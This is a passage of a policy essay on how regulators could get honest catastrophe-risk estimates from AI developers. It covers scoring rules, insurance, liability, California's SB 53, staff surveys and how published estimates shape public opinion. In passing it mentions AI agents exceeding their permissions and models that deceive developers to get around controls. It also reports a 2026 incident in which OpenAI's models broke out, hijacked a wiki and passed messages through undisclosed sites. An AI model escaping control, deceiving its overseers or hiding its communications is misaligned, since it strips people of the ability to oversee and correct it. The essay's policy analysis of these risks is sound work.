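| Brier, 1% | $980.1 million | $100,000 | $9.900 million |
| Brier, 0.01% | $999.8 million | $10 | $9.998 million |
| Logarithmic, 1% | $500 million | $1.09 million | $6.08 million |
| Logarithmic, 0.01% | $1 billion | $11,000 | $10.01 million |

Under the Brier score, understating the estimate costs the developer an expected 0.0099² × $1 billion, or about $98,000. The amount is small because the developer would owe nearly the full $1 billion after a catastrophe whichever estimate it had filed. If the model would earn $10 million a day, launching 14 minutes earlier would make up the $98,000.

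The logarithmic score is about 40 times better at deterring shading, because it depends on the ratio between 1% and 0.01% and not just the difference between them. Shading then costs about $3.9 million, which is still less than half a day's earnings.

A regulator could increase the penalties. If an honest filing would delay the launch by 30 days, the developer would gain $300 million by understating its estimate. To cancel that gain, the maximum Brier penalty would have to be about $3 trillion, and the logarithmic penalty for a company that had filed 0.01% would have to be about $76 billion. Few companies could pay either sum, especially after causing a catastrophe, when they would also owe money to the victims.

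After extinction, nobody would be left to collect a penalty, so the regulator could charge developers only in years when humanity survived. Under the Brier rule, that charge is *r*² × $1 billion, where *r* is the reported probability, so it is lowest when *r* is zero. A developer that cared only about the charge would therefore report no risk, whatever it believed. Taking a deposit in advance wouldn't help, because a refund would be worthless to the developer after extinction.

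### How long a track record would have to be

A regulator may not be able to detect a forecaster's habit of overstating small risks, even from many forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for there to be a 95% chance that the better forecaster has the better score.

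The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total. On those events, the gap between their expected scores is on the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the gaps shrink to about 0.0001 and 0.000001. Because scores also vary greatly by chance, detecting a gap of size *d* takes roughly 1/*d*² forecasts, which is 10^8 for the logarithmic rule and 10^12 for the Brier rule.

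These figures somewhat understate how well scoring rules work, because Narayanan and Kapoor have the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. A rough calculation on otherwise identical assumptions puts the number of forecasts needed at about 100,000 under either rule, and only about 1,000 if every question concerned an event rarer than 1%. A regulator that chose its questions well would need far fewer than a trillion forecasts, but no AI regulator has even a thousand resolved forecasts of rare disasters.

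Their calculation also concerns a forecaster who overstates small risks, whereas understatement is easier to catch. Suppose a developer files 0.01% for each of 300 independent events that really have a 1% chance. There is a 95% chance that at least one of them will happen, compared with 3% if the filings were right. Supervisors rely on the same logic when they back-test banks' risk models. To test estimates of catastrophe this way, though, the regulator would need 300 independent catastrophic risks, and it would detect the understatement only after a catastrophe had happened.

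### When the estimate changes the outcome

The usual proof that a scoring rule rewards honest forecasts assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 for both the forecaster and the person requesting the forecast. A regulator that collects estimates of the probability of catastrophe in order to prevent one intends to influence the event, so the assumption doesn't hold.

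Suppose the regulator requires extra safeguards from any company that reports a risk of 5% or more, and these safeguards would cut a model's risk from 6% to 1%. If the developer reports 5% or more, the risk falls to 1%, and if it reports less, the risk stays at 6%, so no figure it reports can be accurate. Under the Brier score, its best choice is to report exactly 5%, which brings in the safeguards but is five times the remaining risk.

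Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this problem is general. Even when an accurate report exists, a different report usually has the best expected score, and in their simulations errors of more than 5–10% were common. They also found a partial fix for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast has only a limited influence on the outcome, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to an accurate one. No rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. A threshold like the one above gives a tiny change in the estimate a large effect, so the fix would work better for a regulator that tightened its requirements gradually.

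A regulator could try to avoid the problem by asking for two estimates, one with the safeguards and one without, but it would see only one of them tested. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm noticed that this undermines honesty in decision markets, where experts forecast the results of each option before somebody picks one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power.

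The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The company will pay the expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it picks. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because wind's forecast needed no improvement. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting solar's forecast. The company then makes the worse investment, and because it never tries wind, the lie is never tested.

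An AI developer could similarly claim that a compulsory pause would raise the risk to 20% by letting a careless rival get ahead. If the claim persuaded the regulator not to order a pause, nobody would ever score it.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision maker who wants to guarantee that forecasters have an incentive to be honest must give every option some chance of being chosen. A regulator would therefore have to decide by lottery and occasionally release a model it thought too dangerous. It could make the chance of release tiny, but it would then have to make the scores larger to compensate, and it already can't make them large enough.

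The developer also differs from Chen's expert in caring which option the regulator picks. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain looks likely, and a weather forecaster who gets a kickback if the ceremony moves to a relative's banquet hall. The mayor can cancel out the forecaster's stake, for instance by paying a bonus equal to the kickback whenever the ceremony goes ahead in the park. An ordinary scoring rule then gives the forecaster an incentive to report honestly.

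The equivalent for AI is to pay a developer $300 million when its own estimate leads to a $300 million delay, or to charge it $300 million when it gets permission to launch. Either would remove the incentive to distort the estimate. But the payment would reward companies for having dangerous models, and the charge would wipe out the profit from safe ones. The regulator would also have to know the cost of the delay, which the developer would have a strong incentive to misstate. Boutilier shows that if the regulator's guess is slightly wrong, the remaining incentive to lie is limited, so an approximate charge could still help.

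### Scoring forecasts that come due

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score, so a regulator could instead score forecasts of events that happen within months. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes this for decision markets. If experts forecast something observable that the decision doesn't affect, the decision maker can score them without using a lottery to make the decision.

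A regulator might ask each developer for the probability that an outside team will get past its weapons filters within 40 hours of trying, that its next model will reach a given score on a hacking test by 30 June, or that staff will find an AI agent exceeding its permissions in the next quarter. Penalties deter developers from understating these probabilities much better because the events are fairly common. A developer that believes 20% but reports 2% raises its expected penalty by 0.18² of the maximum, about 330 times the increase from reporting 1% as 0.01%. If the maximum is $10 million per question, the increase is $324,000 per question, or about $16 million over fifty questions.

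A developer must not control whether its own forecasts are judged correct. A company that has forecast few incidents can appear accurate by not looking for them, and Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because staff were collecting material for METR. Outside testers should therefore decide the outcome of as many forecast questions as possible.

California's official count of incidents would be a poor thing to forecast, because the law defines incidents so narrowly that every company could forecast zero and be right for years. According to the California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. For example, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report this only if somebody is hurt or killed, although it must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls in a way that materially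 raises catastrophic risk. The law didn't cover a 2026 hack that involved OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

A question can also be easy to settle but of little use to a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters put the probability at 96%. But the question defines intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but they think passing these exams would be weak evidence even about whether AI will replace workers.

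Scoring rules seem best used on developers' forecasts of how often their safeguards will fail, provided the questions are well chosen. They would reward developers for knowing and admitting the failure rate, but not for understanding how a failed safeguard leads to a catastrophe.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that nobody will be able to settle in time. Organisers divide good forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer sensibly, the best strategy is to try to forecast accurately, because the others' forecasts will probably be close to the truth. The 2022 tournament on existential risk used a version of this method for its questions about 2100.

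Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions whose answers could later be checked. In early June 2021, they had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group $100 prizes for the best Brier scores and a second group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that the prizes would go to people drawn at random.

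On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the third group, whose accuracy didn't affect their reward. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the third group. So people can forecast about as well when their reward depends on other people's forecasts as when it depends on the facts, at least for oil prices a few weeks ahead.

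The researchers then asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how eleven policies and two packages of policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged, and the researchers consider their recommendations sound in hindsight. This exercise is closer to what an AI regulator needs, since nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies governments didn't adopt. But the teams had months of data on the virus, and forecasters have nothing comparable on superintelligence.

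Karger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. Suppose three people each forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They win if all three do careful work and say 500 million, but they also win if all three simply say zero. The researchers propose including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, so that matching that person's answer requires real work.

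Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would be enough for AI. With so little evidence, more effort may not make forecasts more accurate. Forecasters who want to match one another can also start from the published medians of 2022, so agreement in the next tournament might only show that they had read those results.

Private information is an even bigger problem for self-reported estimates. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language scores better by ignoring it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that in a team of 50, where each member has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But when a developer has found something alarming in an unreleased model, the chance that outsiders know is close to zero. Reciprocal scoring would reward the developer for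 leaving the finding out of its estimate, although such knowledge is the main reason to ask developers.

So the method suits panels of outsiders better than companies. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who support the method, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but they think even this could save an enormous number of lives.

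### Insurance and liability

An insurance contract can make a company back its estimate with money. Suppose the law requires every developer to insure against $1 billion of damage. An insurer offers full cover for $10 million a year, or a policy under which the developer pays the first $500 million of damage for $2 million a year. The second policy saves $8 million but adds an expected loss of *p* × $500 million, where *p* is the yearly probability of the damage, so its expected cost is lower only if *p* is below 1.6%. A developer that believes the risk is 0.1% will take it, and one that believes the risk is 5% will probably pay for full cover.

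The insurer, and a regulator who could see the contract, can infer something about the developer's beliefs from this choice without asking for a percentage. They learn only a range, but lying about it would be expensive. The inference also depends on the developer being able to pay its share of the damage. A developer with only $200 million could lose at most that amount, not $500 million, so it would choose the cheaper policy at risks of up to 4%. For a catastrophe far larger than the developer could pay for, its choice of policy reveals almost nothing about the probability.

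Liability's effect on honesty depends on the rule. If victims have to prove that the company was careless, a high estimate helps their case, so the company has a reason to avoid making one. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, praises the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, which barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Such a rule may well make companies safer, but it also gives them more to lose by admitting to a high estimate.

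Under strict liability, the company pays for the damage however careful it was, so its estimate matters much less in court. It gains little by hiding the figure and has a financial reason to get it right for its own use. Courts can still add punitive damages for recklessness, so some incentive to hide it remains. Strict liability therefore fits better with compulsory reporting than fault-based liability does. California adopted neither strict liability nor compulsory reporting of these estimates in SB 53. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators traded away liability provisions and weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

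### Penalties for false statements

A ban on lying has a large advantage over a scoring rule because investigators can check a filing against internal messages without waiting for a catastrophe. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) supports such checks, using a model where forecasts influence events. In that model, ordinary proper scoring rules fail to prevent manipulation, but a simple class of rules prevents it once somebody can audit the forecaster, for instance by subpoenaing documents.

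SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators added this exemption in an amendment that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. If a company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000. That is almost exactly what the company would expect to lose under the billion-dollar Brier rule by reporting 0.01% when it believes the probability is 1%. Under the old maximum, the expected penalty would have been $1 million, which is still a small fraction of the cost of a delayed launch.

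The exemption is sensible, because without it a company could be penalized for an honest mistake about something nobody understands. But it also protects almost any estimate, because experts disagree so widely that a company could probably find one who considers its figure reasonable. The ban also doesn't address a company that sincerely believes the probability is 0.1% because it has never investigated the risk carefully.

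In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one critic argues that the ban will make companies say less about catastrophic risk, because any statement about it now carries some legal danger and the safest course in interviews and blog posts is to say nothing. Someone replies that developers can't stay silent altogether, because the law also requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The critic agrees but notes that nothing requires executives to discuss the subject on podcasts.

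The duty to publish seems to make it harder for developers to stay silent in official documents, and a duty to give a number would make it harder still. But most of the figures in this debate, including Amodei's 25%, come from remarks that no law required. If lawyers persuade executives to stop making such remarks, the public could lose estimates that are franker than those in filings. A $1 million penalty probably wouldn't cause this, but a much larger one might.

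### Anonymous estimates from staff

A regulator could also have an independent contractor ask every researcher at every large developer for the same probability, under the same definition. The contractor would give the regulator the spread of answers for each company, without the researchers' names. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10% could then say so without worrying about how a manager would react or whether the answer would affect a product launch.

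SB 53 doesn't provide for this, although it includes some of the necessary procedures. A large developer must run an internal channel through which certain employees can anonymously report dangers, send monthly updates to those who do, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. The law protects employees who take such concerns to the state, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that they can also report false or misleading statements about a company's safety framework. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary of staff reports with the names removed.

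But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger they report must be "specific and substantial". Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* complains that whistleblowers will have to show more than a good-faith concern, which departs from the usual standard. That complaint applies better to reports made outside the company, since the internal channel is open to employees who believe in good faith that there is such a danger. A researcher who has no evidence of wrongdoing but puts the chance of extinction at 10% over the decade, mostly because of models that don't exist yet, would struggle to fit that estimate into a whistleblower report.

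Anonymity removes the fear of being punished for a high answer, but owning shares in the company could still bias an employee's estimate. Employees could also answer strategically, since nobody can hold them to what they say. If 90 of 100 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other ten are campaigners who agree to say 90%, the average rises to 10.8%, while the median stays at 2%. A regulator should therefore look at the median and the spread. To protect anonymity, it should also leave out teams so small that colleagues could guess who said what.

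The survey would be most useful when compared with the company's own filing. If a company files 0.1% and the median among its researchers is 5% for the same event, the regulator has good reason to ask for the documents behind the 0.1%, though both figures could be wrong. The contractor could also give each researcher a permanent code and add a few questions whose answers will be known within the year, such as whether outsiders will break the next model's filters. After several rounds, it could tell the regulator whether the researchers who forecast best are more worried than their colleagues, without identifying anyone.

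## What published estimates do to public opinion and politics

A company might report a 0.1% probability of catastrophe when the median estimate among its researchers is 5%. The two figures would give the public quite different ideas of the danger, and few readers could check either. Critics of publication worry that people will absorb whichever number they see first. Supporters reply that people should change their minds when they hear from a well-informed source. Opinion polls can't show which of these caused a change in opinion.

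### Anchoring and learning

People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. In the classic demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the gap.

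The Many Labs project, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, repeated a later version of the experiment with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The researchers told some participants that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, then asked both groups to estimate the distance. On four questions of this kind, the two groups' answers differed by about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large.

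Both statements about New York in Klein's study were true, so participants could reasonably take them as hints. Results with plainly arbitrary numbers are less consistent. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated a well-known experiment in which an arbitrary price affected how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect.

A developer knows more about AI than a wheel of fortune does about the United Nations, so some movement towards its estimate is reasonable. Suppose that a reader thinks the risk is 2% and a developer publishes 10%. A simple way to describe the reader's response is

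new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × published figure,

where the weight *w* should depend on how informed and honest the reader thinks the developer is. If *w* is 0.25, the reader moves to 4%. A researcher could find out how much of that was anchoring by showing the same 10% to a second group and telling them that a computer had picked it at random. If the second group moved from 2% to 3%, anchoring would account for about half of the shift.

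People seem to consider who is speaking. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when its maker had paid for the trial as when the government had, even if the trial was rigorous. In a 1978 experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, a politician who criticised a polluting company seemed more sincere and was more persuasive when he was addressing a pro-business audience.

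A developer's low estimate would probably reassure people less than the same estimate from METR. A high estimate from a developer's own researcher might be more convincing than one from a campaigner, unless readers took it as a boast about the product's power. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving people the same probability of an AI catastrophe and varying who it comes from.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

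The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament and found that people's estimates depended greatly on how it asked. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. The AI figure was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

The institute later went back to people from the same survey, its research director told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It showed them a list of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction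 from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Separating the two effects would take four groups, answering in percentages or in odds, with or without examples. When the institute cut the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the rarest one left. They may have had no figure in mind, only a belief that the risk belonged at the bottom of whatever scale they were given. Karger also recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the risk of extinction at about 15%.

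A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the question format probably affected the tournament's own forecasters less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. But as of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute hadn't yet tried the second format on either group. A regulator that surveyed developers' staff would be wise to use the same format and examples every year. Otherwise it might report a fall in concern that came entirely from a change in the questionnaire.

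The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then overestimate it. When one group of pollsters let people name threats themselves, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities. Publishing a tiny probability could therefore worry people more than publishing nothing.

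### What warnings change

In 2023, the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that fear of extinction crowds out concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, disputes *Nature*'s view.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

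The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction throughout. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines seemed to lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the researchers didn't find this effect in the larger third experiment.

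So a handful of headlines changes opinion a little and probably doesn't distract people much. But the experiments tested warnings rather than companies' own probability estimates, and a single survey can't show what a year of such headlines would do.

An hour of argument may change opinion more than a published estimate does. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after. They assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and chose from ranges of probability. The median answer for extinction or permanent loss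 of human power rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, but 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. But a misleading talk could also make people more confident. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just listened to for an hour.

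Settled opinions are much harder to shift. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and they hardly moved towards each other, even though each side knew the other's estimate. If the same holds outside these projects, official estimates would mostly influence people who haven't thought about AI risk before, which is probably most voters.

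### September 2026

The closest thing to a real test of publishing such estimates came when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his warning on 8 September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked there for four months and gave up his equity. Several current employees backed him, including Samuel Marks, who wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years", and Evan Hubinger, who gave an estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

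Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a few Republicans, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring AI systems to have a kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked for prudence because "we need AI to flourish". House Republican leaders showed little urgency, and President Trump said the danger didn't concern him, as Reuters reported.

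One senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is one politician's reaction, but it suggests that a developer who published a high estimate might lose credibility with some of the officials it hoped to persuade. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because their own staff would then not have to learn the subject.

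Polls don't show clearly whether public opinion changed. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% of whom thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Eight days after Coxon's post, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a figure ten points higher. The same day, the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The two articles seem to describe one poll, which Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributes to Politico.

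The ten-point difference isn't good evidence of a rise, because the two polls apparently asked different things. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might well call it moderate but wouldn't call it likely. Comparing the wrong questions could also make it look as if nothing had changed, since 63% in the 2025 poll thought it likely that AI would escape human control. "Terrified" is also a strong word for people who may only have chosen "moderate".

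Even a perfect pair of polls couldn't isolate the effect of Hubinger's number. Coxon's original warning didn't contain a percentage. He had also just quit a valuable job, and his former colleagues had publicly agreed with him. Congress already had other reasons to worry about AI. Stan (2026) recounts in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that OpenAI's models had broken out and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had hijacked a German wiki for two months. That same week, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages. Sanders was organising a briefing for senators on the incident and the wider danger, and an election was eight weeks away.

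Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton had published similar or higher figures well before this without provoking a comparable reaction, which suggests that the number wasn't the main cause. Coxon's resignation probably mattered more, because he gave up valuable equity and that made his warning more credible. A company that reports 10% in a routine filing gives up much less, and its filing might attract far less attention.

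### Panic, fatalism and false reassurance

There is little sign that frightening estimates cause panic. In the YouGov survey in which most people thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People evidently keep using a technology that they say may kill them. Some may be resigned to the risk, and others may not mean much by "likely", which would fit how easily the institute's respondents went from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

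The risk that published estimates make people fatalistic is harder to rule out. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed experiments on frightening messages, with more than 27,000 participants in all. On average the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the desired direction, and they worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger. Most of this research is about matters like smoking, where the reader can act alone. A citizen who reads that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can't do much except vote or write to a politician, so a bare number might well discourage people. Publishing the number beside a proposed rule and the estimated risk under that rule would at least give them something to support.

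A high estimate can also look wrong later even if it was right. If the true risk over a decade is 10%, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens, and many people will then say that the forecasters raised a false alarm. Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a record of false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking warnings seriously.

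Low official estimates can be dangerous too. In March 2009, an Italian civil protection official told the people of L'Aquila, who had felt tremors for months, that there was no danger. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 of them. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of his assurance, and a court convicted him of manslaughter. An AI developer has more reason to reassure people than he did, because it wants to sell its model.

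On this evidence, false reassurance is a more serious worry than public alarm, at least when a developer estimates the risk of its own model. Readers may discount a low figure from a company with a stake in the answer, as Kesselheim's doctors did, but they can't know how much to discount it. Frightened people tend to ask questions, and in September their representatives began asking for hearings and bills. An unquestioned figure of 0.01% could do more harm, and a regulator that published it without comment would add to its authority.

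### How to present the figures

Readers understand numbers more consistently than words. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) compared probabilities given in words, numbers or both. When numbers were included, with or without words, people were better at telling low probabilities from high ones and less likely to default to fifty-fifty than when they saw words alone. Numbers may also help forecasters. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who had given a low probability and turned out to be inaccurate kept more credibility if they had used a number.

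The format of an estimate also affects how alarming it seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of the research, says that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less alarming than the same risk with a larger numerator, such as "5 in 100". It recommends giving the same risk in more than one format, and using frequencies for probabilities below 1%. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. If two developers filed estimates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000, the estimates would be easier to compare as 5 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000.

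Publishing estimates as ranges shouldn't damage trust much. In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a numerical range to a statistic reduced people's trust only slightly, while a vague verbal admission of uncertainty reduced it more. But they tested fairly narrow ranges, for statistics such as unemployment, and nobody knows how readers would respond to a range as wide as 0.01% to 10%.

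Comparisons with familiar risks are useful but easy to misuse. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is roughly 1 in 100, so a 1% chance of extinction would be about as dangerous to each person. But a fatal car accident leaves almost everyone else alive. A 0.01% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which a comparison with the risk from lightning would not show.

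The choice of time horizon can exaggerate a disagreement. Karger's worried and sceptical groups gave estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 that differed by a factor of 250. When he asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Estimates for several dates would show readers that the sceptics weren't ruling out a later disaster.

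Publishing several estimates side by side should weaken the influence of any one number, provided they all answer the same question. Printing reasons why each figure could be wrong may help even more. In an experiment published in 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price that was too high or too low. The price influenced the experts much less if they first had to think of arguments against it. A regulator could therefore print a developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 beside the median estimate among its staff, an outside panel's estimate and the best short argument that the developer's figure is too low.

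## Whether a regulator can act on the numbers

A regulator has to decide whether to allow a release, demand better safeguards or send in inspectors. A developer's estimate, however accurate, helps with that decision only if some figure the developer might report would change it.

### When a report changes the decision

Suppose a new model's risk of causing a catastrophe is either 0.01% or 1%, and the regulator thinks the two equally likely, so it puts the risk at 0.505% before hearing from the developer. Developers of the safer models always report "low". Developers of the riskier models report "low" 80% of the time, because they are dishonest or don't know better, and "high" the rest of the time.

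Of 100 such companies, 50 safe ones and 40 risky ones would report "low". The average risk among those 90 is

(50 × 0.01% + 40 × 1%) ÷ 90 = 0.45%,

so the reassurance has barely lowered the regulator's estimate. The other ten companies report "high", and all of them have risky models.

A regulator that intervenes whenever the risk exceeds 0.1% will intervene at 0.45%, 0.505% and 1%. It would do the same without the report, so the report is of no use to it. A regulator with a limit of 0.48% would intervene against every company without reports, but with them it lets the 90 "low" companies go ahead.

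The reports change this second regulator's decisions but help it only a little. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and intervention costs $4.8 billion per company and removes the risk entirely. Intervening then breaks even at a risk of 0.48%. With the reports, the regulator pays $4.8 billion in one case out of ten and accepts an expected loss of $4.5 billion in each of the other nine, which saves an average of $270 million per company compared with intervening against everyone. If it could tell safe models from risky ones perfectly, it would save an average of $2.35 billion. The regulator also has to know how often risky companies say "low". If the true rate were 95% instead of 80%, the average risk behind a "low" report would be 0.49%, and the regulator should ignore the reports and intervene against everyone.

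The reports would affect the stricter regulator's decisions only if risky companies said "low" less than 10% of the time. They are already useful to a more lenient regulator with a limit of 0.7%, which would otherwise let every company proceed but can use the reports to stop the ten that admit they are risky.

Cheap precautions are worth their cost even if the risk of catastrophe is small, so a regulator should require them of every developer without waiting for estimates. The estimates matter more for expensive measures, such as halting the training of a new model, but those measures also give a company the most reason to report a low probability.

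The strict regulator will intervene whatever the developer reports, but it must still decide whether to focus on the filters on dangerous requests, the defences against theft, or the monitoring of the company's own AI agents. A single probability doesn't help with that decision, but the analysis behind it might. Nuclear regulators have had half a century to compare the usefulness of the two.

### The Reactor Safety Study

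Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a complicated machine will have a serious accident by tracing chains of failures and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 20 years. It then depends on two diesel generators, each of which fails 3% of the time. If both fail, the operators have to restore power before the batteries run down, and one time in ten they don't manage it. The yearly frequency of this accident is

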